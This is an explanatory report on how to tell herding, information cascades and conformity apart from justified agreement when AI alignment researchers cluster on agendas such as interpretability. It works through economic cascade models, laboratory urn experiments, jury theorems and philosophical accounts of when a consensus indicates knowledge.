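# Telling herding from justified convergence among AI alignment researchers

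## What herding and justified convergence mean

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Nobody yet knows which approach will work, so researchers pursue several, some of which attract many people and others only a handful. An approach may become popular because many researchers weighed good evidence and reached the same answer, or because they followed one another. The two can look identical from outside. Economists encountered the same problem in financial markets and have worked on it since the early 1990s.

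A *research agenda* is a line of work with a shared problem, shared methods and a stated reason why it should make AI safer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists dozens. One example on the review's website is "pragmatic interpretability". Its problem is hidden goals and similar dangers in AI models, its methods are lightweight tools for reading and steering a model's internal activity, and its stated reason is that such tools could quickly give developers ways to monitor and control what they build.

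Five research agendas matter most in this report. *Interpretability* researchers study the internals of neural networks to explain what the networks compute. *Alignment training* changes a model's behaviour through further training, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. *Scalable oversight* researchers look for forms of human feedback that still work when the AI is more capable than the person checking it. The best-known proposal, according to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. *Evaluations* test whether a model has a particular capability or tendency, such as the ability to finish long tasks without help, which is one of the categories in the *Shallow Review*. *Agent foundations* researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study what an idealised agent is, and hope to understand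 this before anyone builds one.

*Clustering* means that many researchers work on the same agenda, whatever the cause. An example would be half of a year's new alignment researchers going into interpretability.

### Twenty researchers, five histories

Suppose twenty researchers enter the field one after another and each chooses interpretability. An outsider has a list of names, dates and choices. At least five different histories could have produced that list.

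The researchers may have had separate evidence that pointed the same way. One trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity and used it to detect the model lying. Another watched a safety-trained model misbehave and concluded that outward behaviour reveals too little. Each had a *private signal*, which is evidence that others cannot see directly. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) point out in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that a signal can be private even when all the relevant information is public, because each person's opinion of that information's quality stays private. For example, twenty people can read the same interpretability paper and differ in how far they trust it.

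Researchers may also agree because they judged the same evidence separately. A *common shock* is an event or result that everyone sees at about the same time and that affects them all. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a plausible case. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an online history that draws on a table of 323 events, connects it with a surge in work on evaluations and governance. The standard example in finance is a sudden rise in interest rates. Shares become less attractive, so many investors sell in the same week without needing to know what the others are doing.

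Nineteen of the twenty might instead have asked the same experienced researcher and taken her advice. *Deference* means knowingly adopting another person's judgment in place of one's own. For example, a new doctoral student with no view on interpretability might go along with a supervisor who has worked on it for ten years. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "fashion leaders" for people whom others believe to have more precise private information. In its model, if the leader chooses first, even a small advantage is enough to make everyone else follow, so all twenty choices would reflect only one person's evidence.

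An *information cascade* is a run of choices in which each person rationally follows earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. It can happen without a recognised expert. For example, in a line of twenty researchers, the first two choose interpretability on their own evidence. The third has run an experiment that went badly for interpretability, but she reasons that the first two probably saw something good and that her one bad result does not outweigh it, so she joins them. The fourth cannot infer her result from her choice, so he has only the first two choices and his own evidence to go on, as she did. The same is true of everyone after him. Each person has reasoned correctly, but what the last eighteen knew has had no effect on the outcome.

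In the remaining history, jobs, funding or tools draw researchers to the same topic. Arb Research lists interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so a graduate who wants to do safety research inside a large AI company will find openings in interpretability. Free software also makes the topic easy to enter. Once someone has released a trained sparse autoencoder (a tool meant to split a network's internal activity into readable concepts), a student can start a project in an afternoon. Grants are a weaker candidate. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts itemised grants for interpretability at only about $1 million, and estimates that scientific attention to the topic is about 37 times what that sum would predict. The comparison leaves out company salaries, so it is evidence against a pull from philanthropic money but has little bearing on a pull from jobs.

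Real clusters will usually mix several of these. For example, a widely read result leads a company to hire, the job openings attract students, and the students ask one another where to apply.

### Which of these is herding

*Herding* is choosing an agenda because others chose it, and so giving one's own evidence less weight than one would have alone. By Bikhchandani and Sharma's test, an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others did, but holds back once she learns that they held back, or the reverse. Similarly, an alignment researcher herds if he would have worked on agent foundations, but picks another agenda because he sees his cohort picking it. The test is clear, but a record of researchers' actual choices can't settle it, because it depends on what they would have chosen without knowing what others chose.

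In their illustration, 100 investors are deciding whether to invest in an emerging market. Privately, 20 think it worthwhile and 80 do not. If they pooled their assessments, they would stay out, but they decide at different times and do not share what they know. If the first few to decide are among the optimistic 20, some of the 80 revise their beliefs and invest, more follow, and most of the 100 may end up in a market that most of them had privately judged a bad bet. The same process could lead alignment researchers to converge on interpretability even if most of them had privately judged it a bad bet.

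*Justified convergence* is agreement that arises because people responded soundly to evidence, whether separate or shared. It includes agreement among twenty researchers who each ran their own experiments, or among twenty who each read the same paper carefully. Bikhchandani and Sharma call the finance counterpart "spurious herding", where people with similar problems and similar information make similar decisions. They warn that distinguishing it from intentional herding may be impossible in practice.

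Deference and the common pull fit this division less neatly. A student who follows a well-informed supervisor may be acting as sensibly as anyone in the field, but he is still herding if the supervisor's opinion changed his choice, because that choice no longer reflects his own evidence. Herding can therefore be reasonable, as it is in an information cascade, where everyone reasons correctly. A researcher who joined an interpretability team because it had a vacancy has neither copied her peers nor judged the agenda. Her choice adds to the clustering but is neither herding nor justified convergence.

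*Social proof* means treating a choice's popularity as a reason to make it, without working out what that popularity reveals. It is less reflective than a cascade, in which people conclude that earlier choices probably carry information. Bikhchandani and colleagues recall a 1969 experiment in which the experimenters' accomplices stood and stared up at nothing, and passers-by gathered and stared too. A student does much the same by choosing interpretability because its workshop was the fullest room at the conference, without ever asking why the others had come.

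Economists do not use these words uniformly, which can mislead a reader who moves between literatures. For Bikhchandani and colleagues, a "herd" is an outcome in which everyone acts alike from some point on, which is closer to clustering than to following. They compare two cases. When people see each other's evidence as well as their choices, everyone eventually settles on the correct option, and the herd is fully justified. When people see only choices, the herd often forms on the wrong option. A cascade can also occur without a herd. If an option gets worse as more people take it, a long run of adoptions may persuade the next person to refuse it, regardless of her private evidence.

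To tell these cases apart, it helps to know each person's *independent impression*, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry contrasts it with an "all-things-considered" belief, which allows for deference, and traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning favours agent foundations, but she learns that most people she respects favour interpretability and decides that they are probably right. Her all-things-considered belief now favours interpretability, and she may well work on it, but her independent impression has not changed. The philosophical paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes the same state, in which a person accepts that the experts are probably right while the original view still seems correct, and argues that such inclinations can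 make a group of inquirers more accurate. If the researcher tells colleagues only her final view, they will count the majority's opinion a second time and lose hers. Some institutions have guarded against this. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, so the juniors gave their opinions before hearing their elders.

An *identification strategy* is a research design that separates one cause from others that would produce the same data. Counting choices can't do this. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier empirical work on markets for reading clusters of trades as herd behaviour, since a common reaction to public announcements can produce the same clusters. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed the problem more directly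 by eliciting their subjects' beliefs as well as their choices. An alignment fellowship could do something comparable by giving all its applicants the same reading, showing a random half of them which agendas earlier fellows had picked, and comparing the agendas the two halves choose. A difference larger than chance would have to come from seeing the earlier fellows' choices.

### "Information cascade" on LessWrong

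LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, uses "information cascade" more loosely. On its *Information Cascades* page, a cascade occurs when people update on other people's beliefs. This may be rational for each person, but it can still leave the community with a self-reinforcing opinion that does not reflect reality. According to the page, the problem is that people share a conclusion without sharing what led them to it.

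In *Distribution of info-cascades across fields?*, Bird Concept and Pace (2019) asked the forum how common and how large such cascades are in communities that seek intellectual progress. They offered a prize pool of up to $800 for answers to a series of related questions. As a starting point, they cited a 2009 study in which Greenberg used a citation network to trace how a very uncertain biomedical claim became established knowledge. The question drew two comments and no estimate. One commenter proposed an "anti-cascade", in which people consider an idea both false and in bad taste to discuss, so they gather less evidence about it and disregard the evidence that exists. One of the commenter's examples was how the wider IT community had viewed artificial general intelligence until recently. An alignment agenda could lose researchers in the same way.

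The economists' definition is narrower, since it requires that a person's own evidence no longer affects the choice at all. A researcher might grow keener on debate after hearing that her colleagues like it, but would still drop it if her own experiment failed. She meets LessWrong's definition because she has updated on beliefs whose causes she does not know, but she does not meet the economists' definition because her own evidence could still change her choice.

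The two versions also differ in how confident people become. In the economists' basic model, everyone understands that late choices carry no new information, so confidence stops rising after the first few choices and followers remain only mildly persuaded. In the pattern that worries LessWrong's users, people count the same evidence repeatedly. If ten posts repeat one person's opinion that debate will not scale, a newcomer counts eleven separate opinions, and people become more certain as more of them repeat it. A private survey would therefore find hesitant followers in the first case and convinced ones in the second.

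### Cause, evidence and numbers

People arguing about a crowded research agenda often treat three questions as one: what led researchers to choose it, whether their agreement is evidence that it is good, and whether the right number of people work on it. Answering one does not settle the others.

How strongly agreement supports an agenda depends on what caused it. Suppose interpretability and its best rival start at even odds, and each researcher's private signal points to the better agenda 60 percent of the time. Each signal favouring interpretability then multiplies its odds by 1.5, so twenty independent ones give about 3,300 to 1. If the same twenty choices came from a cascade that began with the third person, only the first two carry information, and the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues gives a 63 percent chance that interpretability is better, or about 1.7 to 1. If all twenty instead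 deferred to an expert who is right nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1. If they all relied on one paper, their agreement adds little to that paper's own evidence, though they may catch its errors. If they chose interpretability because that was where the jobs were, their agreement is almost no evidence for it, unless the employer had good grounds for creating those jobs.

That 63 percent also means that a cascade can settle on the best agenda. Suppose interpretability is the best choice and the first two researchers saw it succeed. Five of the later researchers had bad luck with their own experiments and would have chosen another agenda if left alone, but they followed the others and so ended up with the best one.

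Independent judges can all be wrong. For example, twenty researchers who have never met might each test interpretability tools on small networks, because their university budgets allow nothing larger, and conclude from the tools' success that the agenda is sound. If the tools then fail on large networks, all twenty are wrong for the same reason, even though no one copied anyone. The figure of 3,300 to 1 doesn't apply here, because it holds only when errors are unrelated.

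How many people should work on an agenda depends on how much one more person would add. If the most promising agenda already has twenty researchers, and they are enough to run its best experiments, the twenty-first would do more good in scalable oversight, even if scalable oversight is less promising overall. But each newcomer may also make the next one more productive, by writing software or training students. A cluster that grew by imitation can therefore end up at about the right size. And if twenty people each correctly judge that interpretability is the best agenda and join it for that reason, there may be nobody working on scalable oversight, even though all twenty would agree that somebody should.

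## What theory predicts under each explanation

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the simplest model of an information cascade in 1992, the same year Abhijit Banerjee published a similar one. Their model is small enough to work through by hand. It has two options, two possible truths and two kinds of private signal, so Bikhchandani and colleagues call it the simple binary model in their 2021 review.

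### The binary model, person by person

Suppose interpretability and scalable oversight each have a 50 percent chance of being the better agenda. Researchers choose between them one after another, and each wants only to pick the better one. Each researcher has one private signal, which favours the better agenda 70 percent of the time, and errors in different researchers' signals are independent. Researchers can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

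Ann chooses first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it. Say it favours interpretability.

Bob sees Ann's choice and works out her signal from it. If his own signal also favours interpretability, he joins her. If it favours scalable oversight, the two signals cancel, and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob have both chosen interpretability. She knows that Ann's signal favoured it and that Bob's probably did, although he may have tossed a coin. If Carol's own signal favours scalable oversight, interpretability still has a 57 percent chance of being the better choice, so she joins them. She would also have joined if her signal had favoured interpretability, so the cascade has begun, and Dan and everyone after him will join too.

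If Ann and Bob had chosen different agendas, Carol would have known that their signals conflicted, so she would have ignored both and followed her own, as Ann did. Researchers in this model therefore only need to track one agenda's lead over the other. If neither agenda leads, they follow their own signals. If one leads by one researcher, they join it if their signal agrees and toss a coin if it doesn't. If it leads by two, they join it whatever their signal.

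The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two choices. Suppose interpretability really is better. For Ann and Bob both to choose it, Ann's signal must be right (0.7), and Bob's must either be right (0.7) or be wrong and followed by a lucky coin toss (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). That gives 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. By the same reasoning, both choose scalable oversight with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. In the remaining 21 percent of cases they split, and Carol and Dan replay the same game with the same odds. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), which is about 25 percent. The review gives the general formula for a correct cascade, where *p* is the accuracy of one signal:

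P(correct) = *p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

At *p* = 0.7 this is 75.3 percent. Ann would have been right 70 percent of the time on her own, so watching others adds about five percentage points. The two-thousandth person gains no more from it than the twentieth. The chance that a cascade has begun is 79 percent after two choices and 96 percent after four.

If twenty researchers in a row choose interpretability, but everyone after the second was in a cascade, an outsider can learn only from the first two choices. With signals that are right 70% of the time, the odds that interpretability is better are then 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1. If all twenty had chosen independently, the odds would be (7/3)²⁰ to 1, or about 23 million to 1.

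The odds are 3 to 1 partly because Bob flips a coin when he has no reason to prefer either option. If people in his position trusted their own signals instead, two identical choices would always mean two identical signals, so the odds would be 5.4 to 1 and cascades would be right 84 percent of the time. The review describes a version in which Bob slightly overrates his own evidence and so never needs the coin. His overconfidence doesn't make his own choice less accurate, since he would otherwise have picked at random, and it improves the decisions of everyone after him.

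A little extra expertise or early information can make a field less accurate. If Ann is a "fashion leader" whose signal is known to be right 71 percent of the time, everyone follows her, and the line's accuracy falls from 75 percent to 71. A public report of the same quality, released before anyone chooses, would have the same effect.

### When researchers see evidence as well as choices

If everyone instead publishes their signal, Carol can see whether Bob agreed with Ann or tossed a coin, and each later researcher can count all the signals so far. The twentieth, who has her own signal and nineteen others, picks the better agenda about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent when she sees only choices.

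An outsider who sees only the twenty identical choices also learns more than before. Following the running count of signals through all twenty steps gives odds of a little over 100 to 1 that interpretability is the better agenda. That is far below 23 million to 1, because the later researchers reused earlier evidence, but still far above 3 to 1. If interpretability were the worse agenda, somebody would probably have seen enough contrary signals to choose differently by then, whereas in a cascade the identical choices would have continued regardless.

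Real research falls between the two versions. If a researcher publishes only the experiments that worked, her colleagues learn little more than her choice of topic. They could know that she works on interpretability without knowing that two of her three projects failed.

Whether a cascade forms also depends on the range of available choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people can adjust their actions finely, and do so in response to small changes in belief, every action reveals some private evidence and no cascade forms. If researchers could divide their week between agendas in any proportion, Carol's unfavourable signal would show up as fewer days on interpretability. But she can only accept or decline a job offer. In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range but still fall into cascades, because only the exact right choice earns a reward and copying someone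 else's guess exactly is often their best hope of making it.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The order of signals should affect the outcome of a cascade. If two signals favour interpretability and two favour scalable oversight, everyone joins whichever agenda the first two favour. Two isolated communities facing the same question, with signals that are each right 70 percent of the time, would settle on different agendas 37 percent of the time. Communities that share their evidence openly would seldom differ for long.

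Cascades should also be fragile. Suppose a thousand people have joined interpretability in a cascade, and someone then publishes an unfavourable result that is as reliable as one private signal. The odds drop from 3:1 to about 1.3:1, and the next person with an unfavourable signal of her own will leave. If twenty people had instead chosen interpretability independently, the odds would still be nearly 10 million to 1 after the same result.

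Even the possibility that the better option has changed can make people go back to relying on their own signals. In one example from the review, there is a 10 percent chance that the better option is redrawn at random just before the 101st person chooses, and so a 5 percent chance that it changes. The 101st person then relies on her own signal, and the chance that the group ends up switching sides is a little over 9 percent, nearly twice the chance that the better option changed. New AI models might affect alignment agendas in this way, by making people wonder whether the old ranking still holds.

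Researchers suddenly abandoning a view is weaker evidence of a cascade than it may seem. If twenty people carefully read the same paper and believed it, they should all change their minds when it fails to replicate. A large group abandoning a view over minor news is stronger evidence of a cascade. But judging whether the news is minor requires estimating how much evidence the group had to begin with, which is already in dispute.

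Cascade theory also predicts that later choices carry no information about the chooser's evidence. If an observer could see everyone's private signals, those of people in a cascade would be unrelated to their choices, while those of people who had chosen separately would match. Open sharing complicates this test. In a community that publishes everything, the twentieth researcher will also rarely let her own signal decide, because nineteen others outweigh it. But she publishes hers, so the twenty-first researcher can use it. To tell the two cases apart, it helps to ask what researchers do with their contrary results after joining an agenda, as well as why they joined.

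The most useful prediction may concern private views. In a correct cascade, 30 percent of followers have signals against the agenda they joined, and in a wrong one 70 percent do. A survey of independent impressions could therefore find that most people working on an agenda would have rejected it on their own evidence. If they had chosen separately, nobody would be working on an agenda that their own evidence opposed. In a cascade, followers' all-things-considered views would still support what they do, as Carol's does when she puts interpretability at 57 percent, so a survey would have to ask for these views as well as independent impressions. Economists have tested several of these predictions in the laboratory, where they can control the signals.

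### Conformity without any inference

People may also match their colleagues simply because standing apart is uncomfortable. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, modelled scientists who care about being right but also like to do what their neighbours do. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, one of which succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other slightly more often. They share their results with their neighbours and update their beliefs correctly. A scientist's expected payoff from a method is

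*k*(*a* − *b*) + the success rate she expects

where *a* is the number of neighbours who used that method last time, *b* is the number who used the other, and *k* is the strength of her wish to conform. She never asks what her neighbours might know.

Suppose she has five neighbours, all using the worse method. She correctly believes that it succeeds 50 percent of the time and that the better method succeeds 60 percent of the time. If *k* is 0.02, the worse method is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to her and the better one is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so she stays with the worse method even though she knows it succeeds less often.

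In simulations with ten scientists and a better method that succeeded 55 percent of the time, groups with no wish to conform reached a correct consensus in 96 percent of runs. When *k*, the strength of the wish to conform, was 0.1, the whole group used the better method in only 55 percent of runs. When *k* was 1, everyone used the same method in 99 percent of runs, but they also agreed about which method was better in only about 16 percent. Results were worse with more methods to choose from. With five methods and *k* at 0.5, groups settled on the best one 19 percent of the time, about the same as picking at random, while groups without conformity did so more than 88 percent of the time.

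These scientists share all their data, which in the binary model would have led them to the truth. Sharing doesn't help enough here because evidence about a method comes only from using it. Once everyone has moved to one method, nobody produces results that could vindicate the other. Likewise, if nobody works on a research agenda such as agent foundations, few new results about its prospects will appear, however openly everyone publishes.

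Weatherall and O'Connor illustrate the gap between belief and action with smallpox inoculation in the 1720s. Charles Maitland had overseen a successful inoculation in Turkey and knew that it worked, but he hesitated to perform it where other English physicians could see him. They also found that conformity did less damage when the better option was much better, and they suggest that it matters whether the person choosing is harmed by a mistake. Doctors who refused to wash their hands, for example, did not themselves die of childbed fever. An alignment researcher may be in a similar position if her agenda's failure would show only years later but her colleagues' opinion of it affects her now.

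The model is highly simplified, and the paper presents many of its detailed results as possibilities rather than forecasts. It presents the general harm from conformity as more robust, because that harm appeared in nearly all the model's settings. The paper also notes that cascades and conformity can produce very similar patterns of behaviour. Both make the outcome depend on early choices and make later choices uninformative. They differ mainly in what people believe and how they respond to new evidence. A follower in a cascade thinks she is probably doing the right thing and will switch to other work when modest contrary evidence appears. A conformist may already think she is doing the wrong thing, and the same evidence can change her mind without changing what she works on.

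| | Separate evidence | The same evidence, judged separately | Cascade | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do early choices decide the outcome? | No | No | Often | Often |
| What does a modest contrary result do? | Very little | Little, unless it undermines the shared evidence | Sends people back to their own evidence | Changes some beliefs but few choices |
| What does the twentieth choice add for an outsider? | As much as the first | A better idea of how the evidence reads | Nothing | Almost nothing |
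| Do people's own reasoning and choice conflict? | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Do people's all-things-considered view and choice conflict? | Rarely | Rarely | No | Often |

### How many independent opinions a crowd is worth

Most real groups are neither fully independent nor fully in a cascade. A standard result in statistics handles the cases in between. Suppose *n* researchers each rate how promising an agenda is, and each rating equals the truth plus an error. If any two people's errors have correlation *r*, the average of the ratings has a variance equal to that of one rating multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent ratings has a variance equal to that of one rating divided by *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be as accurate as the group:

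*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, the judgements of 100 people are equivalent to 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent judgements. For 1,000 people the number is still about 3.3, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the number for 100 people to 9.2. Including people who make different mistakes therefore makes a field's collective judgement much more reliable than adding people who make the same ones.

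The formula works whatever the source of the correlation. Two researchers may make the same error because one copied the other, because they had the same supervisor, or because they consulted the same AI system. But *r* is hard to measure. A hundred similar ratings of one agenda might reflect shared errors or a shared grasp of the truth. Telling these apart requires checking whether people tend to make the same errors across many questions whose answers eventually become known.

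Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examined shared evidence as an important source of correlation between votes. They started from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and jurors' votes are independent given the truth, then the majority verdict of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. But real jurors see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, such as an innocent person's hair that the wind blew to the crime scene, it may fool all of them.

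In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, which each juror interprets separately. The votes are therefore independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. Suppose a defendant is known to be guilty, but the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The evidence must be badly misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit as well. In Condorcet's model, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

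Suppose the evidence in a case points to the correct verdict 80 percent of the time, and each juror has a 70 percent chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. A single juror is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. A majority of 21 jurors is right 78 percent of the time. No jury can do better than 80 percent, because adding jurors only reduces the effect of misreadings, and the evidence itself is misleading in the other 20 percent of cases. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous guilty vote from ten million jurors would raise the odds of guilt only to 4 to 1, so a court that required 95 percent certainty could never convict based on the vote alone.

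*Jury theorems* reworks Condorcet's result with more realistic premises and concludes that, in almost all real applications, it is wrong to claim that large groups are nearly infallible.

To an outsider, then, justified convergence may be hardly stronger evidence than herding. If twenty researchers carefully read the same 80-percent-reliable study and all endorse interpretability, the odds that they are right are about 4 to 1. If the twenty are instead in a cascade, with private signals that are each 70 percent reliable, the odds are 3 to 1. The readers' agreement accurately reflects the available evidence, but the researchers in the cascade may hold twenty private results that would settle the question if someone collected them.

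### When agreement indicates knowledge

*When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) reviews several philosophical accounts of when a person who cannot judge the evidence may infer from a consensus that the experts know something, and proposes another. According to Miller, Alvin Goldman holds that a second expert's agreement counts only if she reached her view by a route at least partly independent of the first expert's. On this view, a guru's devoted followers add no support to the guru's opinion, but someone who critically examines a claim she heard from another person does add support to it. Miller objects that Goldman undervalues groups whose members rely on each other on purpose, since scientists who argue with one another and divide up the work often reach better conclusions than isolated individuals do.

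In 2003, Aviezer Tucker applied the test to groups instead of individuals. He argued that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the group is uncoerced, diverse and large. An example of coercion is the Soviet Union, where scientists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag. A group is diverse, in Tucker's sense, if its members have no common interest, ideology or bias that could explain their agreement. He compares this with a controlled experiment, in which the subjects should share nothing except the treatment. Size matters because chance or a hidden bias can easily produce agreement in a small group. In a passage quoted in Vridar's *how to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025), Tucker writes that small groups can never be diverse enough to exclude hidden biases, even when four scientists work on a problem and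 all agree.

The history of stomach ulcers is a hard case for Tucker. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. Bacteria were the real cause, and in 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself to help prove it. Miller traces the mistaken consensus to several biases that favoured the same answer, although no single bias affected everybody. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, accepted physiology implied that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics.

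Tucker replies that such coincidences become very unlikely as the number of separate biases grows. If each of five groups has an 80 percent chance of being led to the same view by its own bias, all five will hold it only 33 percent of the time. Miller answers that this argument works only if consensus has to be unanimous. Suppose 100 people each have a 95 percent chance of accepting a claim. The chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 percent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 percent. Scientists rarely agree unanimously on anything, so Miller counts very wide agreement as consensus, and biases can produce that fairly easily.

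He proposes three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees. The members must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. The consensus must rest on different kinds of evidence that all appear to support it, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. And the people who agree must be socially diverse. To show why varied evidence is not enough, he imagines that epidemiologists and chemists, using very different methods, all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded every study. The evidence is as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

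These conditions do better than Tucker's on the ulcer case, since doctors had dismissed evidence for a bacterial cause and commercial interests favoured the acid theory. But they are easier to apply in hindsight. A doctor in 1970 would have regarded that evidence as refuted, not suppressed, and so might have judged that the consensus met the conditions. The conditions are also in tension with each other, because people who learn the same standards and background assumptions tend to make correlated errors. Miller limits the problem by requiring only a shared working framework and letting people disagree about what it ultimately means.

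A small, socially close field might have a few hundred members who trained in the same programmes, work for the same employers and read the same forum. Nobody forces them to agree, so the field meets Tucker's first criterion. It fails on size, and also on diversity, because their shared training, employers and reading could explain their agreement. By his criteria, an outsider should infer very little from a consensus there, even if every member has reasoned impeccably.

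Miller's criteria would require the field to agree on what success means, and alignment researchers might not. One might say that interpretability "works" because it finds readable concepts inside a network, while another means that it would catch a model hiding its goals. The criteria also require varied evidence, which even a small group could gather by testing the same claim in different ways, such as reading a model's internal activity, altering that activity and watching the model's behaviour. Social diversity is the hardest condition to meet, and outside reviewers with different employers and training would help most. As Miller stresses, a consensus that fails these conditions gives an outsider no additional reason to believe the field's view, though the view may still be true and reasonable.

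Both philosophers discuss agreement on a claim, whereas a crowded agenda is a pattern of choices. A hundred people may work on interpretability without agreeing that it is the best agenda, or even that it will succeed. An outsider would have to ask them what they believe before applying either set of criteria.

### More people than an agenda needs

A crowded agenda can also result from incentives, without anyone following anyone else. In science, whoever makes a discovery first usually gets most of the credit, which is called the priority rule. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, describes this rule as pulling people in opposite directions. They want a project that is likely to succeed, which draws them to the most promising one, but they also want to finish first, which draws them to projects with fewer competitors. Weisberg also studied how crowding affects a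 scientific community's progress and found the behaviour surprisingly robust.

Michael Strevens has argued that the balance between these pulls usually distributes scientists fairly well. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he considers how it can go wrong. He defines "herding" as an outcome in which one research programme has far more people than would be best, whatever their reasons for joining, so herding in his sense can occur without anyone copying anyone else.

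In a made-up example of how the excess can arise, twenty researchers choose between interpretability and scalable oversight. With *n* people, interpretability succeeds with probability 0.9 × *n*/(*n* + 5) and scalable oversight with probability 0.3 × *n*/(*n* + 5). The two successes are equally valuable, and everyone on a successful agenda is equally likely to get the credit. The best division is 14 on interpretability and 6 on scalable oversight, which yields an average of 0.83 successes. But if each person goes where their expected credit is greatest, 18 end up on interpretability and 2 on scalable oversight, for an average of 0.79. This happens because part of the credit a newcomer to interpretability can expect would otherwise have gone to colleagues, and that part is no gain for the field.

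The rule still helps. If the twenty had cared only about which agenda was more promising, all of them would have joined interpretability, and the average would have been 0.72. The rule helps less when people also misjudge the options. If the twenty slightly underrate scalable oversight, at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the expected credit there is too low to attract any of them, and all twenty join interpretability. Strevens argues more generally that crowding may slow the flow of people into an overrated programme, but more will still join than its merits warrant.

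Finding too many people on an agenda is therefore poor evidence that they followed one another. The remedies also differ. Hiding earlier choices from newcomers could prevent a cascade, but it would not change the choices of twenty people who had each calculated their own chances of credit. Changing the rewards might lead them to choose differently. Weisberg modelled incentives for risky research, similar to some the US National Science Foundation had announced, and found that they improved a community's progress by a small but significant amount.

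## Experiments that control what people see of others' choices

Ordinary records don't show what people would have chosen without seeing others' choices. Experimenters can learn this by giving each person a private signal, so they know which choice that person's own evidence supported, or by randomly deciding who sees earlier choices. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in talent, taste and training, so if their choices differ by more than chance would explain, seeing earlier choices caused the difference.

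### Urns with known signals

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the binary cascade model into a game for undergraduates. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B holds one marked *a* and two marked *b*. The experimenter secretly picks an urn. Players take turns drawing a ball privately and guessing the urn publicly, so each player knows the earlier guesses but not the draws behind them.

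A single draw indicates the right urn two times in three. If a third player draws a *b* but still follows two earlier guesses of A, as the model predicts, the researchers can tell she set her own evidence aside, because they know what she drew.

*Information Cascades: Evidence from an Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) reports on a close copy of this game, played by 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students from the University of Maryland. Groups of five or six played 15 rounds, and the stake on each guess was $4 for professionals and $1 for students. In 441 of the 1,647 decisions, the earlier guesses should have outweighed the player's own draw. Players followed the earlier guesses in 245 of those cases, or 56 percent. The rate was 61 percent for students and 49 percent for professionals, a gap small enough to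 be due to chance.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of investors following others' mistakes against their own signals. Investors did do this, but they chose the wrong urn in only 55 of the 245 decisions to follow. The more common departure from theory was refusing to follow.

Some of that refusal was sensible, because the professionals who guessed early in a round made more mistakes than the students did, so their guesses were weaker evidence of what they had drawn. Alevy and colleagues estimated how likely A was to be right when a third player had seen two guesses of A and drawn a *b*. In theory, the chance is 67 percent. Given the errors people made, it was 59 percent among students and 51 percent among professionals, who therefore had almost no reason to follow. Unlike the students, the professionals also followed more readily when the people ahead of them had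 played well in earlier rounds. Whether a newcomer to alignment should follow her predecessors likewise depends on how carefully they chose, which she may find hard to judge.

In half of the experiment, the number of guesses for each urn was a poor guide to the evidence. The researchers added four *a* balls to each urn, so that A held six *a* and one *b*, and B held five *a* and two *b*. Drawing an *a* then favours A by only 1.2 to 1, while drawing a *b* favours B by 2 to 1, so one *b* outweighs three *a*'s. When the count and the evidence favoured different urns, 44 percent of decisions fitted the evidence, compared with 81 percent of the other decisions in this half. When following the evidence also meant going against their own draw, only 31 percent of players did so. An alignment researcher would face a similar problem if three colleagues had joined an agenda after seeing weak demonstrations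 and a fourth had left it after a decisive test.

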